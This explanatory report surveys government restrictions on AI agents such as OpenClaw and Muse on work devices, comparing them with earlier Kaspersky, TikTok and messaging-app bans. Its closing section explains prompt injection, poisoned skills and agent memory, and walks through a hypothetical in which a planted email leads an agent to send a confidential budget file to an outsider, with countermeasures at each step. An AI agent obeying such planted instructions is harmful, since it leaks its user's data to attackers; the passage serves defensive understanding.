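# Government restrictions on AI agents on official and personal devices

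## What is restricted, and the forms a restriction takes

In early March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. OpenClaw is an AI agent, software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, with access to files, accounts or other programs. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, some employees also had to keep it off personal phones that used their employer's network.

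Public bodies in Hong Kong, Sweden and the United States have since adopted their own rules on AI tools. These rules differ considerably in what they exclude and how strict they are, though headline writers tend to call them all bans.

These restrictions all bind the state's own staff. In the same weeks that Chinese banks were warning employees off OpenClaw, Tencent and JD.com were offering OpenClaw apps to the public, and cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi were promising startups subsidies worth millions of yuan for building on it. These policies conflict less than they seem to, because a government that tells its staff what they may run is acting as an employer. It owns the computers, decides who gets onto the network, and can discipline people who ignore its rules. To forbid the same program to the public, it would need a law binding people it does not employ, and would have to enforce that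 law on machines it does not own. The distinction is not always clear. One of The Star's sources said the Chinese ban extended to the families of military personnel, which no ordinary employer could demand. Still, nearly everything governments have done about agents on work devices is what an employer might do, and it should not be taken as a judgment on whether citizens should have agents.

### The same task, done by a chatbot and by an agent

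Suppose an official receives an email asking for a meeting next week.

A chatbot is an AI program that answers in text and takes no action on the user's files or accounts. To use one here, the official copies the email into the chat window and asks for a polite reply. The official then checks the calendar, chooses Tuesday at ten, corrects the chatbot's draft, pastes it into the mail program, sends it and enters the appointment. The company behind the chatbot receives only the email the official chose to share, and the official reads the reply before it goes out.

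With an agent, the official types an instruction such as "answer my meeting requests" and leaves it to work. The agent opens the inbox, finds a request, looks for a free hour in the calendar, writes a reply, sends it from the official's address and adds the appointment. For this it needs standing permission to read the mailbox, read and change the calendar, and send mail in the official's name. It also has to look through a lot of unrelated mail to find the meeting requests.

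So the official makes the important decision once, when granting access, and after that may not see every piece of text that leaves the office or every message the agent sends. This worries security staff, especially because an outsider can hide instructions in an email that the agent then obeys (prompt injection). A careful user can regain some control. *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* (Lee, 2026) relays official advice to start with read-only permissions and to make the agent ask before it sends messages or deletes files. The same advice warns against setting these limits only through chat instructions, which agents do not follow consistently, so the limits belong in the settings of the connected apps.

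Official descriptions of agents emphasize different features. In guidelines of May 2026 that mostly promote the technology, Chinese regulators define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Hong Kong's privacy commissioner focused on access. The commissioner's office said agents pose higher privacy risks than ordinary chatbots because by default they generally have more access to files and account credentials, according to AFP's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw*. Access is probably the more useful criterion for a workplace rule, because an IT department can check whether a program has a login to the mail server but has no good way to check how autonomous the program is.

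A product's brand name is a poor guide to whether it is a chatbot or an agent. A vendor can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to the user's mailbox, and may well keep the same name.

### OpenClaw and Muse

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot. It is open-source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code for free. According to OpenClaw's website, an independent American non-profit foundation looks after the project. Steinberger now works at OpenAI, which is one of the foundation's donors but does not own the program.

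OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, under Windows, macOS or Linux. It stays running in the background and checks at intervals for tasks. *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), a United Nations University blog post, contrasts this with chatbots that wait for a prompt. Users instruct OpenClaw through their existing messaging apps, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, so an official on a train can have an office computer find a document and send it to someone. With full access, OpenClaw can read and write files, fill in web forms and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Users can also confine it to a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine.

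OpenClaw has no AI model of its own, so the user picks one. *Model Providers*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, lists American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and models that run locally. The choice affects where data goes. The program and its memory stay on the user's computer, but if the model runs on a company's servers, OpenClaw sends that company whatever the model needs to read to do the job. Two officials with the same copy of OpenClaw can therefore send their mail to different continents. The text stays on the user's computer only if the model runs locally.

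OpenClaw is awkward to write rules about because it has no seller in the usual sense and exists in many versions. Tencent, Alibaba and the AI startups Moonshot and MiniMax have each released their own adaptations, with MiniMax's called MaxClaw, and OpenClaw's site lists Microsoft's Autopilot as another product built on OpenClaw. Staff who are told not to install "OpenClaw" have to guess whether the instruction covers these products.

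Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in 2026, has nearly the opposite design. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control the user's email and calendar on command. Its growth also shows how fast personal agents are spreading. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave that figure on a call with analysts that Veiga (2026) reported on 21 October in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. The figure doesn't show how many people kept using the agent or gave it access to their work, but some of those 10 million people must have government jobs.

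The two designs pose different problems for employers. OpenClaw leaves a program on a computer, where an IT department can look for it. Muse runs elsewhere, so an employee who connects a work mailbox to it from home leaves little trace except a permission in the account's settings.

An employer has more control over managed devices than personal ones. A managed device is a computer or phone whose settings and permitted software the employer controls remotely. A personal device is one the employee owns, whether or not it connects to the employer's network. The employer can block a program from being installed on a managed device, but mostly has to rely on the employee's word for a personal one. It can still refuse a personal device a connection to its network, and the Chinese notices covered private phones in this way.

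### From advice to a ban on purchase

Governments have used six measures, listed here roughly from mildest to strictest: advice, prior approval, an approved list, a ban on installation, an order to remove and a ban on purchase.

Some governments issue advice, which is not binding. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026) and two other agencies issued the guidance on personal agents mentioned above on 6 November, shortly after Muse reached the country. They wrote it for consumers, but it also advises people to check with their employers before connecting work accounts. Governments can also issue advice alongside stricter measures. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* noted that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines for OpenClaw in the week of the Chinese notices.

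Under a prior-approval rule, an employee may use the tool once a superior agrees. Some of the Chinese notices required only this. The rule can be anything from an effective ban to extra paperwork, depending almost entirely on how readily the superior approves requests.

With an approved list, the employer names the tools that staff may use and bars the rest. The list for US Senate staff has three entries, according to Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*: Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and the Enterprise version of ChatGPT. New products are excluded by default, so nobody has to keep track of them to bar them, but an employee who wants to use one has to wait until someone has examined it.

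A ban on installation applies only to particular software. On 16 March 2026 Hong Kong's technology secretary, Sun Dong, said his bureau had reminded departments not to install OpenClaw, for the time being, on computers linked to the government network. The ladder places this above an approved list in strictness because it ranks measures by their effect on one product, which makes it a bad guide to how much software a workplace shuts out overall. That instruction alone would not stop a Hong Kong civil servant from installing another agent, while a Senate aide may not use any.

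An order to remove software requires someone to find the copies already installed. Several of the Chinese bodies told staff who had installed OpenClaw to notify a superior, for a security check and possible removal. The search is harder when the restricted product is built into another one. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's software off government hardware, and Kitson (2026), in *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*, describes the order as also covering third-party applications built on DeepSeek's technology. To comply, an agency has to know which AI model its other suppliers use.

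*US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same order bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek products. A purchase ban ranks highest among the restrictions because it affects the procurement office and the supplier's income as well as the employee, and because it covers products that nobody has installed yet. It would do very little against OpenClaw, which is free and which an employee can download without asking the procurement office.

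### Supplier, program or function

The other thing that varies is what the rule is aimed at.

A supplier-based restriction excludes a product because of who makes it or which state can compel its maker. The American order on DeepSeek is the clearest recent example, and Stan summarizes the reason for it as the risk that sensitive data could reach Beijing. Such a rule applies largely regardless of what the software does, so it covers a DeepSeek chatbot that never accesses files as well as a DeepSeek agent with access to the whole hard disk.

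A program-specific restriction names one program and gives that program's risks as the reason. Hong Kong's instruction is of this type. Sun described excessive permissions, data leaks and system breaches as risks of OpenClaw. Such rules are quick to write, which is useful when a program spreads as fast as OpenClaw did in China. But they become outdated as new agents appear, because excessive permissions are a hazard with any agent and a rule that names one program doesn't cover the next.

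A function-based restriction excludes software for what it can do, regardless of who makes it. Under Senate policy, as Chen describes it, staff may not use a tool that can get into the chamber's files, messages or other resources on its own, which rules out Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic. Such a rule also covers products that do not exist yet, but someone has to judge each product against it, and may have to do so again after an update.

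An example shows how the three kinds of rule differ. Suppose an official runs OpenClaw with a DeepSeek model on a work computer and has connected it to the office mailbox. This setup would break all three. If the official switches to an Anthropic model, a rule against DeepSeek no longer applies. If the official then replaces OpenClaw with Muse, a rule against OpenClaw no longer applies either. The function-based rule still applies, because a program is still reading the office's mail on its own.

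Sweden fits the scheme less well. Its Government Offices, the body that serves the ministers, blocked ChatGPT and Claude on work computers from 26 October 2026 but kept Microsoft's Copilot. The Offices cited the risk to information security from AI tools whose developers have no formal agreement with them, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). Some staff can still use both blocked products through an internal platform, Intric. The restriction seems to depend on whether the supplier has a contract and which route the data takes. The supplier's nationality apparently doesn't matter, since Microsoft and OpenAI are both American.

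What a rule restricts is often better evidence of its motive than the accompanying statement. A government has little reason to exempt a foreign state's chatbots if it mainly fears that state reading its files, or to exempt domestic agents if it mainly fears agents. Distrust of foreign suppliers alone does not easily explain the Chinese notices. An Austrian programmer created OpenClaw, but it runs well on Chinese models, and some of China's largest technology companies were distributing versions of it.

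## The earlier bans on Kaspersky, TikTok and messaging apps

Governments had told their employees to remove other programs before OpenClaw. The United States barred software from Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based antivirus company, from federal computers in 2017, and did the same in 2023 with TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both restrictions were based on who supplied the software. Hong Kong took another approach in October 2024, when it barred the Chinese app WeChat and the American services WhatsApp and Google Drive from most government computers. An AI agent can have the same deep access to a computer as antivirus software and, like messaging and storage services, can send office material to outside servers.

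### Kaspersky and the access that antivirus software needs

An antivirus program has to look everywhere malicious code might hide, so it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can read any file on the machine. It also stays in constant contact with its maker, receiving signatures, which are descriptions of new malware, and sending back suspicious files for analysis. Kaspersky did this through the Kaspersky Security Network. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the US Commerce Department's eventual case against the company, this network could help someone collect a user's IP address, physical location, downloaded files and account names, and some of the websites visited.

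The traffic is risky in both directions. Kaspersky wrote the indicators used to flag suspicious files and could change them daily, so the bureau argued that someone could use them to search for sensitive documents instead of malware. Updates could also deliver malicious code, or the company could withhold an update to leave chosen customers open to attack.

Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, told a House subcommittee in November 2017 that all antivirus software gets broad access to the systems it runs on. Her other two concerns were specific to Kaspersky. Some of its officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law let intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept traffic crossing Russian networks. *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), the appeals court's opinion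 in the company's later lawsuit, recounts this testimony. Russian jurisdiction was the reason to expect that Kaspersky's access would be used to do damage. The American rules that followed dealt only with jurisdiction, so an agency could replace Kaspersky with another antivirus program that had just as much access.

### The 2017 directive and the statute

Kaspersky lost its standing in Washington in about half a year. Between March and July 2017 the company came up in at least five congressional committee hearings. At one, Senator Marco Rubio asked six heads of intelligence agencies whether they would install its software on their own computers, and all six said no. On 11 July the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, dropped Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors (Center for Internet Security, *Cyber Alert*, 2017), though this did not affect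 copies already installed.

The Department of Homeland Security turned to those on 13 September with a binding operational directive, a type of order that executive agencies have to follow. The Department of Homeland Security's *BOD 17-01* gave them three deadlines, all counted from the day of issue:

- Within 30 days, each agency had to look for Kaspersky products and report what it had found, on how many machines, and how it had searched. An agency that found nothing had to report that too.
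- Within 60 days, it had to submit a removal plan, which listed its contracts with the company, the security functions it would lose, any replacements and the cost.
- At 90 days, it had to start carrying out the plan, and then report every 30 days until no copies remained.

The directive set no deadline for completion. It did not apply to national security systems or to certain Defense Department and intelligence agency systems. It also did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, and it exempted Kaspersky's threat intelligence and training services.

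Congress went further in December 2017, in section 1634 of the annual defense authorization act. From 1 October 2018, no part of the federal government could use hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". This wording covers Kaspersky components inside other companies' products, which are much harder to find than Kaspersky-branded programs. The section also covered Kaspersky's successors, parent companies and majority-owned firms. It included no procedure for finding these products, so agencies had to devise their own, as they now must for DeepSeek's technology in third-party applications.

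### Public evidence and the lawsuits

The public record contained much more about what Russia could do through Kaspersky than about what it had done. Kaspersky Lab pointed out in its 2018 complaint against the statute that Homeland Security officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. But the government's argument didn't depend on the company's guilt, so the company couldn't really rebut it by proving its good faith. One expert witness, Sean Kanuck, testified that Russian surveillance laws could give Moscow access to federal computers through Kaspersky without the company's willing collaboration.

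The most damaging specific allegation came in October 2017, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had obtained classified files after a National Security Agency contractor took them home and put them on a computer running Kaspersky's antivirus. Kaspersky replied that its software had flagged an archive of hacking tools as malware and uploaded it for analysis, and that the company had deleted the files after an analyst recognized them and had shared them with nobody. Even by this account, the antivirus had copied secret material from a private computer to the company during normal operation, which a rule for federal systems would not have prevented.

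Kaspersky challenged both American measures in court. It argued that the directive violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, and that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. A district court dismissed both suits, and the federal appeals court in Washington affirmed the dismissals on 30 November 2018. The suit over the directive failed because the statute covered more products and more agencies, so striking down the directive alone would not have helped the company.

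The suit over the statute depended on whether excluding Kaspersky counted as punishment, because the government conceded that the law singled the company out. The most important test is whether the burden reasonably serves some purpose other than punishing. Judge Tatel found that protecting federal networks was such a purpose, and stressed that the government had ended only its own use of the products, leaving everyone else free to buy them.

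Kaspersky argued that Congress could have chosen a milder measure, such as giving the ban an expiry date, exempting services, or letting the company stay if it stopped operating in Russia. It also suggested debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a contractor from future government business. Debarment was the most serious of these suggestions because it comes with procedural protections, but it stops only new contracts, so copies of Kaspersky's software already on federal machines would have stayed there. Kaspersky also said that a fair law would cover every security company that does business in Russia or uses Russian networks. The court answered that Congress could start with the company the experts had warned it about.

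The ruling sets a low standard of proof for restrictions of this kind. The case ended on a motion to dismiss, so the court never held a trial on whether Kaspersky had helped Russian intelligence. It said a substantial chance of serious harm was enough, and Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences".

### The 2024 ban on sales

The court had relied partly on the public's freedom to keep using Kaspersky. The Commerce Department largely removed that freedom in June 2024. The government was no longer acting as an employer, so it needed a different power. It used Executive Order 13873, which lets the department prohibit technology transactions with companies subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk. The ban was the first of its kind, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's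 *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024).

The case took almost three years. The Justice Department referred it to the Commerce Department in August 2021, and Commerce subpoenaed Kaspersky in May 2022. The company received the initial finding in October 2023 and responded in writing in January 2024.

Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Its main defense was that staff in Russia could see only data that they could not attribute to an individual or that went into aggregate statistics. It also said it had safeguards against malicious code, and offered to change its American operations and staffing and add technical protections. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the company's leaders could rewrite its internal data policies at will and that its engineers could design systems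 that bypassed them. The bureau also noted that Kaspersky's own user agreements listed device identifiers and location among the data collected, and that these together could identify a person. It argued that new American staff would make little difference while employees abroad kept their technical access.

This argument is reasonable if the worry is what a state could force a company to do, since the state could make the company break almost any promise. But the argument is hard to check in detail. The bureau put its full rebuttal in an appendix that is confidential because it contains business information, so outsiders can read that each proposed safeguard fell short, but often not exactly why.

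From 20 July 2024 Kaspersky could make no new agreements with Americans for the banned products. From 29 September it could no longer supply updates or run its Security Network in the United States, and nobody there could resell the software or build it into other products. Purely informational services, such as threat intelligence and training, stayed legal. (A note that now heads the 2017 directive describes the sales ban as being "without exception", which overstates it.)

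People who already had Kaspersky's software could keep it without penalty, but the bureau urged them to switch because an antivirus program without updates soon misses new threats. By cutting off the supplier, the government affected home computers without inspecting any of them. That would be harder with OpenClaw, which has no single supplier.

### TikTok on federal devices

US officials worried about the data TikTok collects and about Chinese laws that can require its owner, ByteDance, to help with intelligence work. The White House budget office cited the app's risks to "sensitive government data" (Kim, 2023). Unlike Kaspersky's antivirus software, TikTok does not run in the kernel or protect the device from attack.

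Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No TikTok on Government Devices Act in March 2020, and it became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a large spending act, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Demands OMB Expedite Implementation of TikTok Ban on Government Devices* (2023). The Defense, Homeland Security and State departments already had their own bans when the government-wide instructions came out, as Good Morning America's *Biden admin gives federal agencies 30 days to ban TikTok* noted. The act covers "the social networking service TikTok" and any successor developed or provided by ByteDance or an entity owned by ByteDance, and the ban's survival later depended on the word "owned".

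The act left the details to the budget office, which had 60 days to write them. *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023), issued on 27 February 2023, gave agencies 30 days to find and remove the app, prevent new installations and block internet traffic from their equipment to TikTok. Blocking traffic matters because employees without the app could otherwise open TikTok in a browser. Within 90 days agencies had to stop using contracts that might require TikTok, or change them, and after 120 days the prohibition had to appear in relevant new solicitations. Agencies had 30 days to finish removing TikTok but 90 days just to start removing Kaspersky, probably because they didn't have to find a replacement for TikTok before deleting it.

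Agencies could make exceptions for national security, law enforcement and security research, but only where the app was critical to the mission and they had no viable alternative. Each exception had to be for a specific program or operation and could last at most a year. The agency head or a delegate had to approve it and record how the agency would keep sensitive data away from the app. Young ruled out agency-wide exceptions.

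### Contractors and their employees' phones

The memo's removal order covered equipment that agencies own or operate and did not mention employees' own phones. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2023–04; Introduction* (2023) explains that a contracting rule of 2 June 2023 applies the ban to any device used on a federal contract, whether it belongs to the government, the contractor or the contractor's employee. The rule exempts a personal phone that the owner does not use in performing the contract.

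The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.204-27 Prohibition on a ByteDance Covered Application* (2023) is a contract clause that bars contractors from having or using TikTok on devices used for contract work, including employees' own phones. An engineer who reads project email on her phone must therefore delete TikTok from it, and can't keep the app by promising not to open it at work. A colleague who does all his project work on a company laptop can keep TikTok on his phone, even if the phone sits next to the laptop.

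The TikTok rule applies to federal contracts of every size, and 116,133 entities won such contracts in the 2022 fiscal year. According to the Federal Register, most were expected to manage with blocking tools and workplace policies they already had. Unlike the corresponding Kaspersky clause, the rule does not require contractors to report what they find. On personal phones, it depends heavily on employers explaining it and employees following it.

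The boundaries of the TikTok ban are also vague. The ban covers contractor equipment that the contract requires or that the contractor uses to a "significant extent" in doing the work, but not equipment "incidental" to the contract. *Prohibition of TikTok* (2023), a guidance note on the clause, points out that neither the clause nor the budget office defines these terms. The ban does not cover grants or cooperative agreements.

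### Brussels, Ottawa and London

Other governments acted by administrative order in the same few weeks. The European Commission announced its suspension of TikTok on 23 February 2023 and gave staff until 15 March to comply. The suspension covered the Commission's own devices and personal devices enrolled in its mobile device service, as the law firm Winston & Strawn noted. Enrollment is easier to apply as a test than the American one, because the IT department knows which phones are enrolled but may not know which phones people use for a particular contract.

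Canada removed TikTok from government-issued mobile devices on 28 February and blocked further downloads. Its chief information officer had found that the app posed an unacceptable risk to privacy and security, although the minister responsible, Mona Fortier, said the government had no evidence that it had compromised official information. Britain banned TikTok from government devices on 16 March, with immediate effect. The ban did not cover personal devices and allowed case-by-case exemptions, for instance for staff working on online harms. The minister Oliver Dowden called the ban precautionary and also announced that government devices would be limited to third-party apps on a pre-approved list, which makes a separate ban on TikTok almost unnecessary.

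### University devices in Texas

The argument that a government may control its own equipment is harder to apply to public universities, because academics use that equipment for research. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, ordered TikTok off state devices in December 2022, the legislature passed a ban the next year, and public universities blocked the app on their devices and campus networks. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued. One of its members, a University of North Texas professor who studied how young people use social media, said the ban obstructed her research and teaching. The state allowed exceptions for law enforcement and security work but not for academic research.

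Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott*, on 11 December 2023. He treated university devices and networks as a nonpublic forum, which is government property not generally open for public expression. Speech restrictions there only have to be reasonable and neutral between viewpoints. The ban met that test, given the state's concern about data, and staff could still use TikTok on their own devices off the university's network. Eleven days earlier, another federal judge had blocked a Montana law that would have banned TikTok for everyone in that state.

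The Texas ruling gives public employers broad discretion, including to restrict AI agents. Applying a ban to research may still be unwise, because a government that considers an app dangerous presumably wants someone to study it.

### The end of the federal TikTok ban

In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, and the three managing investors, Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX, together hold 45 percent. Congress did not amend the 2022 act, but in July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the act no longer covered the American app.

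The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) reasons that Congress had banned TikTok because of its ownership. It argues that to "own" a company usually means to control it in corporate matters, and that a minority shareholder without control could not undo the joint venture's data protections. A 2024 law that threatened TikTok with a nationwide ban also treats foreign ownership below 20 percent as acceptable. The opinion relies heavily on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel for the facts about control and data. According to that letter, Oracle's American cloud holds sensitive user data, and ByteDance's staff may not access it directly.

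Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* argues that a plain reading of the act still bans the app. ByteDance owns a significant stake, and users did not have to download a new app when the venture took over. The 2022 act also lacks the divestiture exception that Congress wrote into the 2024 law. The Office of Legal Counsel concedes that comparing the two laws, taken alone, could support either reading. It relies instead on the ordinary meaning of ownership and the purpose of keeping data from Beijing. The argument from purpose seems stronger, but it depends on the reliability of the letter about the venture's safeguards.

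On 10 August 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the budget office's 2023 instructions and declared that TikTok may be used on government devices. That declaration is broader than the legal opinion, which deals only with the joint venture's version. By the opinion's reasoning, the act would still cover an app that ByteDance itself supplies in another country. Vought's memo does not mention the contracting clause. That clause copies the act's definition of TikTok, so a contractor could read it in the same narrower way, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation tied its exceptions to the 2023 memo that Vought withdrew.

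Agencies differed on whether to allow TikTok again. FedScoop's *TikTok can be on government phones. Managing it comes next* reported that the Office of Personnel Management allowed limited personal use, as with other social media. NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency decided case by case, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its ban on cybersecurity grounds. The opinion does not interpret the state laws behind state bans, and the American sale did not change who supplies TikTok in Canada or Europe.

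The app itself had hardly changed. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told FedScoop that TikTok still collects a great deal of sensitive data and that only the nationality of the collector is different. Patrick K. Lin of New York University noticed that the new owner's privacy policy allows the app to collect precise location data, which an earlier version said it did not collect. Lifting the ban makes sense if the danger was Beijing reading the data, but a government that also worried about any company tracking its officials' phones would need a rule about tracking. Similarly, a restriction on an AI agent because of its supplier can end when the agent is sold, even if it keeps all its permissions.

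### Hong Kong's rule on messaging and storage

In October 2024, new security guidelines from Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office barred WhatsApp, WeChat and Google Drive from most government work computers. Sun Dong, the technology secretary who later announced the OpenClaw instruction, said hacking had become a more serious problem. Government departments had also suffered several leaks of personal data that year.

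The functions of these products explain why they were chosen, not their nationality. A messaging service can bring a malicious attachment onto an office computer in an encrypted message that the employer's filters can't read. The same encryption hides documents that someone sends out, and an online drive lets someone copy a whole folder to an outside server in a few minutes. A careless employee or a thief with an employee's password can cause these breaches even if the supplier isn't hostile.

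Civil servants could still use the services on their own devices at work, and could ask a manager for an exception. The rule separated the apps from the government's network and files, which protected office computers from anything that arrived through the services. But someone could still photograph a screen with a private phone and send the picture over WhatsApp.

This makes Hong Kong's rule the closest precedent for restricting agents by function. An agent connected to a mailbox can send information out of the office, much as a messaging service can. Oddly, the same government's instruction on OpenClaw was specific to that program.

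### China's limits on foreign phones and security software

Mainland China had restricted foreign technology in state offices well before its notices about OpenClaw. In August 2014 the state newspaper People's Daily reported that the central government's procurement office had dropped the Russian company Kaspersky and the American company Symantec from its list of approved antivirus suppliers, leaving only Chinese ones. The US government acted against Kaspersky three years later. The removal of both companies suggests that the Chinese government objected to foreign control of antivirus software in general.

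China's limits on foreign phones are less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2023 that managers at central government agencies had told staff not to use iPhones and other foreign-branded devices for work or bring them into the office. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that China had issued no law, regulation or policy document banning the purchase or use of foreign phones. Both statements could be true if managers gave the instruction orally or in chat groups. Such instructions are hard for outsiders to verify and for employees to interpret, a problem that returned with the OpenClaw notices. A ban on bringing phones into the building also covers personal devices, and a guard at the door can enforce it without knowing what is on the phone.

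### The restrictions compared

| Target | Stated reason | Instrument | Deadline | Reach to personal devices | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, US agencies, 2017 | Broad access combined with Russian jurisdiction | Binding operational directive | 30 days to find, 60 to plan, 90 to start removal | None stated; covers federal information systems, including contractors' | National security and some defense and intelligence systems; embedded code; threat intelligence and training |
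| Kaspersky, US government, 2018 | Security of federal networks | Section 1634 of the defense authorization act | 1 October 2018 | None stated; covers government use | None in the section |
| Kaspersky, US sales, 2024 | Russian control, data access, possible sabotage | Commerce Department determination | 20 July 2024 for new agreements, 29 September for updates and resale | Indirect, through the end of sales and updates; no penalty for users | Purely informational services |
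| TikTok, US agencies, 2023 to 2026 | Risk to sensitive government data | Act of December 2022 and budget office memo | 30 days to remove | Not mentioned in the memo | National security, law enforcement, security research |
| TikTok, US contractors, 2023 | Protection of government information | Contracting clause 52.204-27 | In solicitations from 2 June 2023 | Yes, if the employee uses the device on the contract | As for agencies; grants not covered |
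| TikTok, European Commission, 2023 | Cybersecurity | Internal decision | 15 March 2023 | Yes, if enrolled in the mobile device service | None announced |
| TikTok, Canada, 2023 | Risk to privacy and security | Administrative order | 28 February 2023 | No | None announced |
| TikTok, UK, 2023 | Precaution over government data | Ministerial decision | Immediate, 16 March 2023 | No | Case by case |
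| TikTok, Texas public universities, 2022 and 2023 | Protection of state data | Governor's order, then state law | Set by the state and each university | On the university's network | Law enforcement and security work; none for research |
| WhatsApp, WeChat and Google Drive, Hong Kong, 2024 | Hacking and data security | Government security guidelines | October 2024 | No; staff may use their own devices | With a manager's approval |
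| Foreign phones, Chinese central agencies, 2023 | None published | Reported instructions from managers; ministry denies any formal ban | None published | Yes, reportedly, inside the office | None published |

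## How an agent on a work device can leak data or do damage

An AI agent has deep access to a device, as antivirus software does, and can send files out, as a messaging app can. Unlike either, it takes instructions in ordinary language and can't reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner's office (PCPD, 2026) found that the main difference between agents and chatbots was access. It worried about outsiders getting into a program that can open saved browser contents and make payments. It also worried that the program could misread a command and delete all of someone's email. The comparison does not depend on who makes the agent.

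### Permissions, keys, add-ons and memory

An agent with full access to a computer can reach almost everything its user can, whereas a phone app normally runs in its own compartment and has to ask before it uses the camera or the contacts. The agent also needs passwords, login tokens and API keys (codes that let one program use another) to act in other services, and it has to keep them where it can use them while the user is away. A thief who copies a key can use it from any computer until someone replaces it, even if the agent has been deleted.

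Users extend agents with add-ons called skills, which strangers write and publish in online catalogs such as ClawHub, the main one for OpenClaw. A skill is typically a folder containing a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that the agent reads the instructions and can run the scripts with its own privileges. A skill for summarizing spreadsheets can therefore read the mailbox if the agent can. OpenClaw also loads plugins, whose code runs inside OpenClaw itself and bypasses the language model, so even a cautious model has no chance to refuse it.

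Agents also keep notes between sessions, and OpenClaw loads its notes as trusted material each time it starts. An instruction that gets into the notes can keep influencing the agent long after the user has deleted the email that carried it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares such agents to early personal computers, which had many features before they had strong isolation or access control.

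### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request, the email it is working on and its notes as one stretch of text. It is useful because it follows instructions in text, but it may also follow any instructions in the email. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection for attacks that exploit this. The user is the victim of prompt injection, unlike in jailbreaking, where users trick a model into breaking its maker's rules.

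Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equally firm separation. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) cites a 2025 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled "Prompt Injection Is Not SQL Injection (It May Be Worse)". Hostile text can arrive by email, but Anthropic points out that an agent that browses the web may also encounter it on any page, or in an advertisement or embedded document.

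Suppose an official has told an agent to answer meeting requests, and an outsider wants an internal budget file.

1. The official connects the agent to the mailbox and, for convenience, to the ministry's shared drive. Narrow permissions would stop the theft here, since answering meeting requests doesn't require the drive.
2. The outsider sends what looks like a meeting request, with a passage meant for the agent that asks it to find the budget and send it on. A mail filter may catch this, but attackers can reword the passage. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) judges OpenClaw's keyword-based protections inadequate for this reason.
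3. The agent opens the email. A well-trained model would treat the passage as part of the email's content and carry on looking for a free hour.
4. If the model obeys instead, the agent searches the drive and opens the budget. Software outside the model could prevent this by closing internal files to any session that has read outside mail.
5. The agent attaches the file to a reply and sends it. A confirmation screen showing the recipient and the attachment would give the official a last chance to notice. A rule that the agent may write only to government addresses would work even if the official wasn't paying attention.
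6. The file is gone. A log of the agent's actions helps the IT department find out what happened, but can't bring the file back.

Sandboxing the agent would not have helped, because it used only the access the official had given it. Sandboxes are better at keeping a malicious script away from the rest of the computer.

### The lethal trifecta

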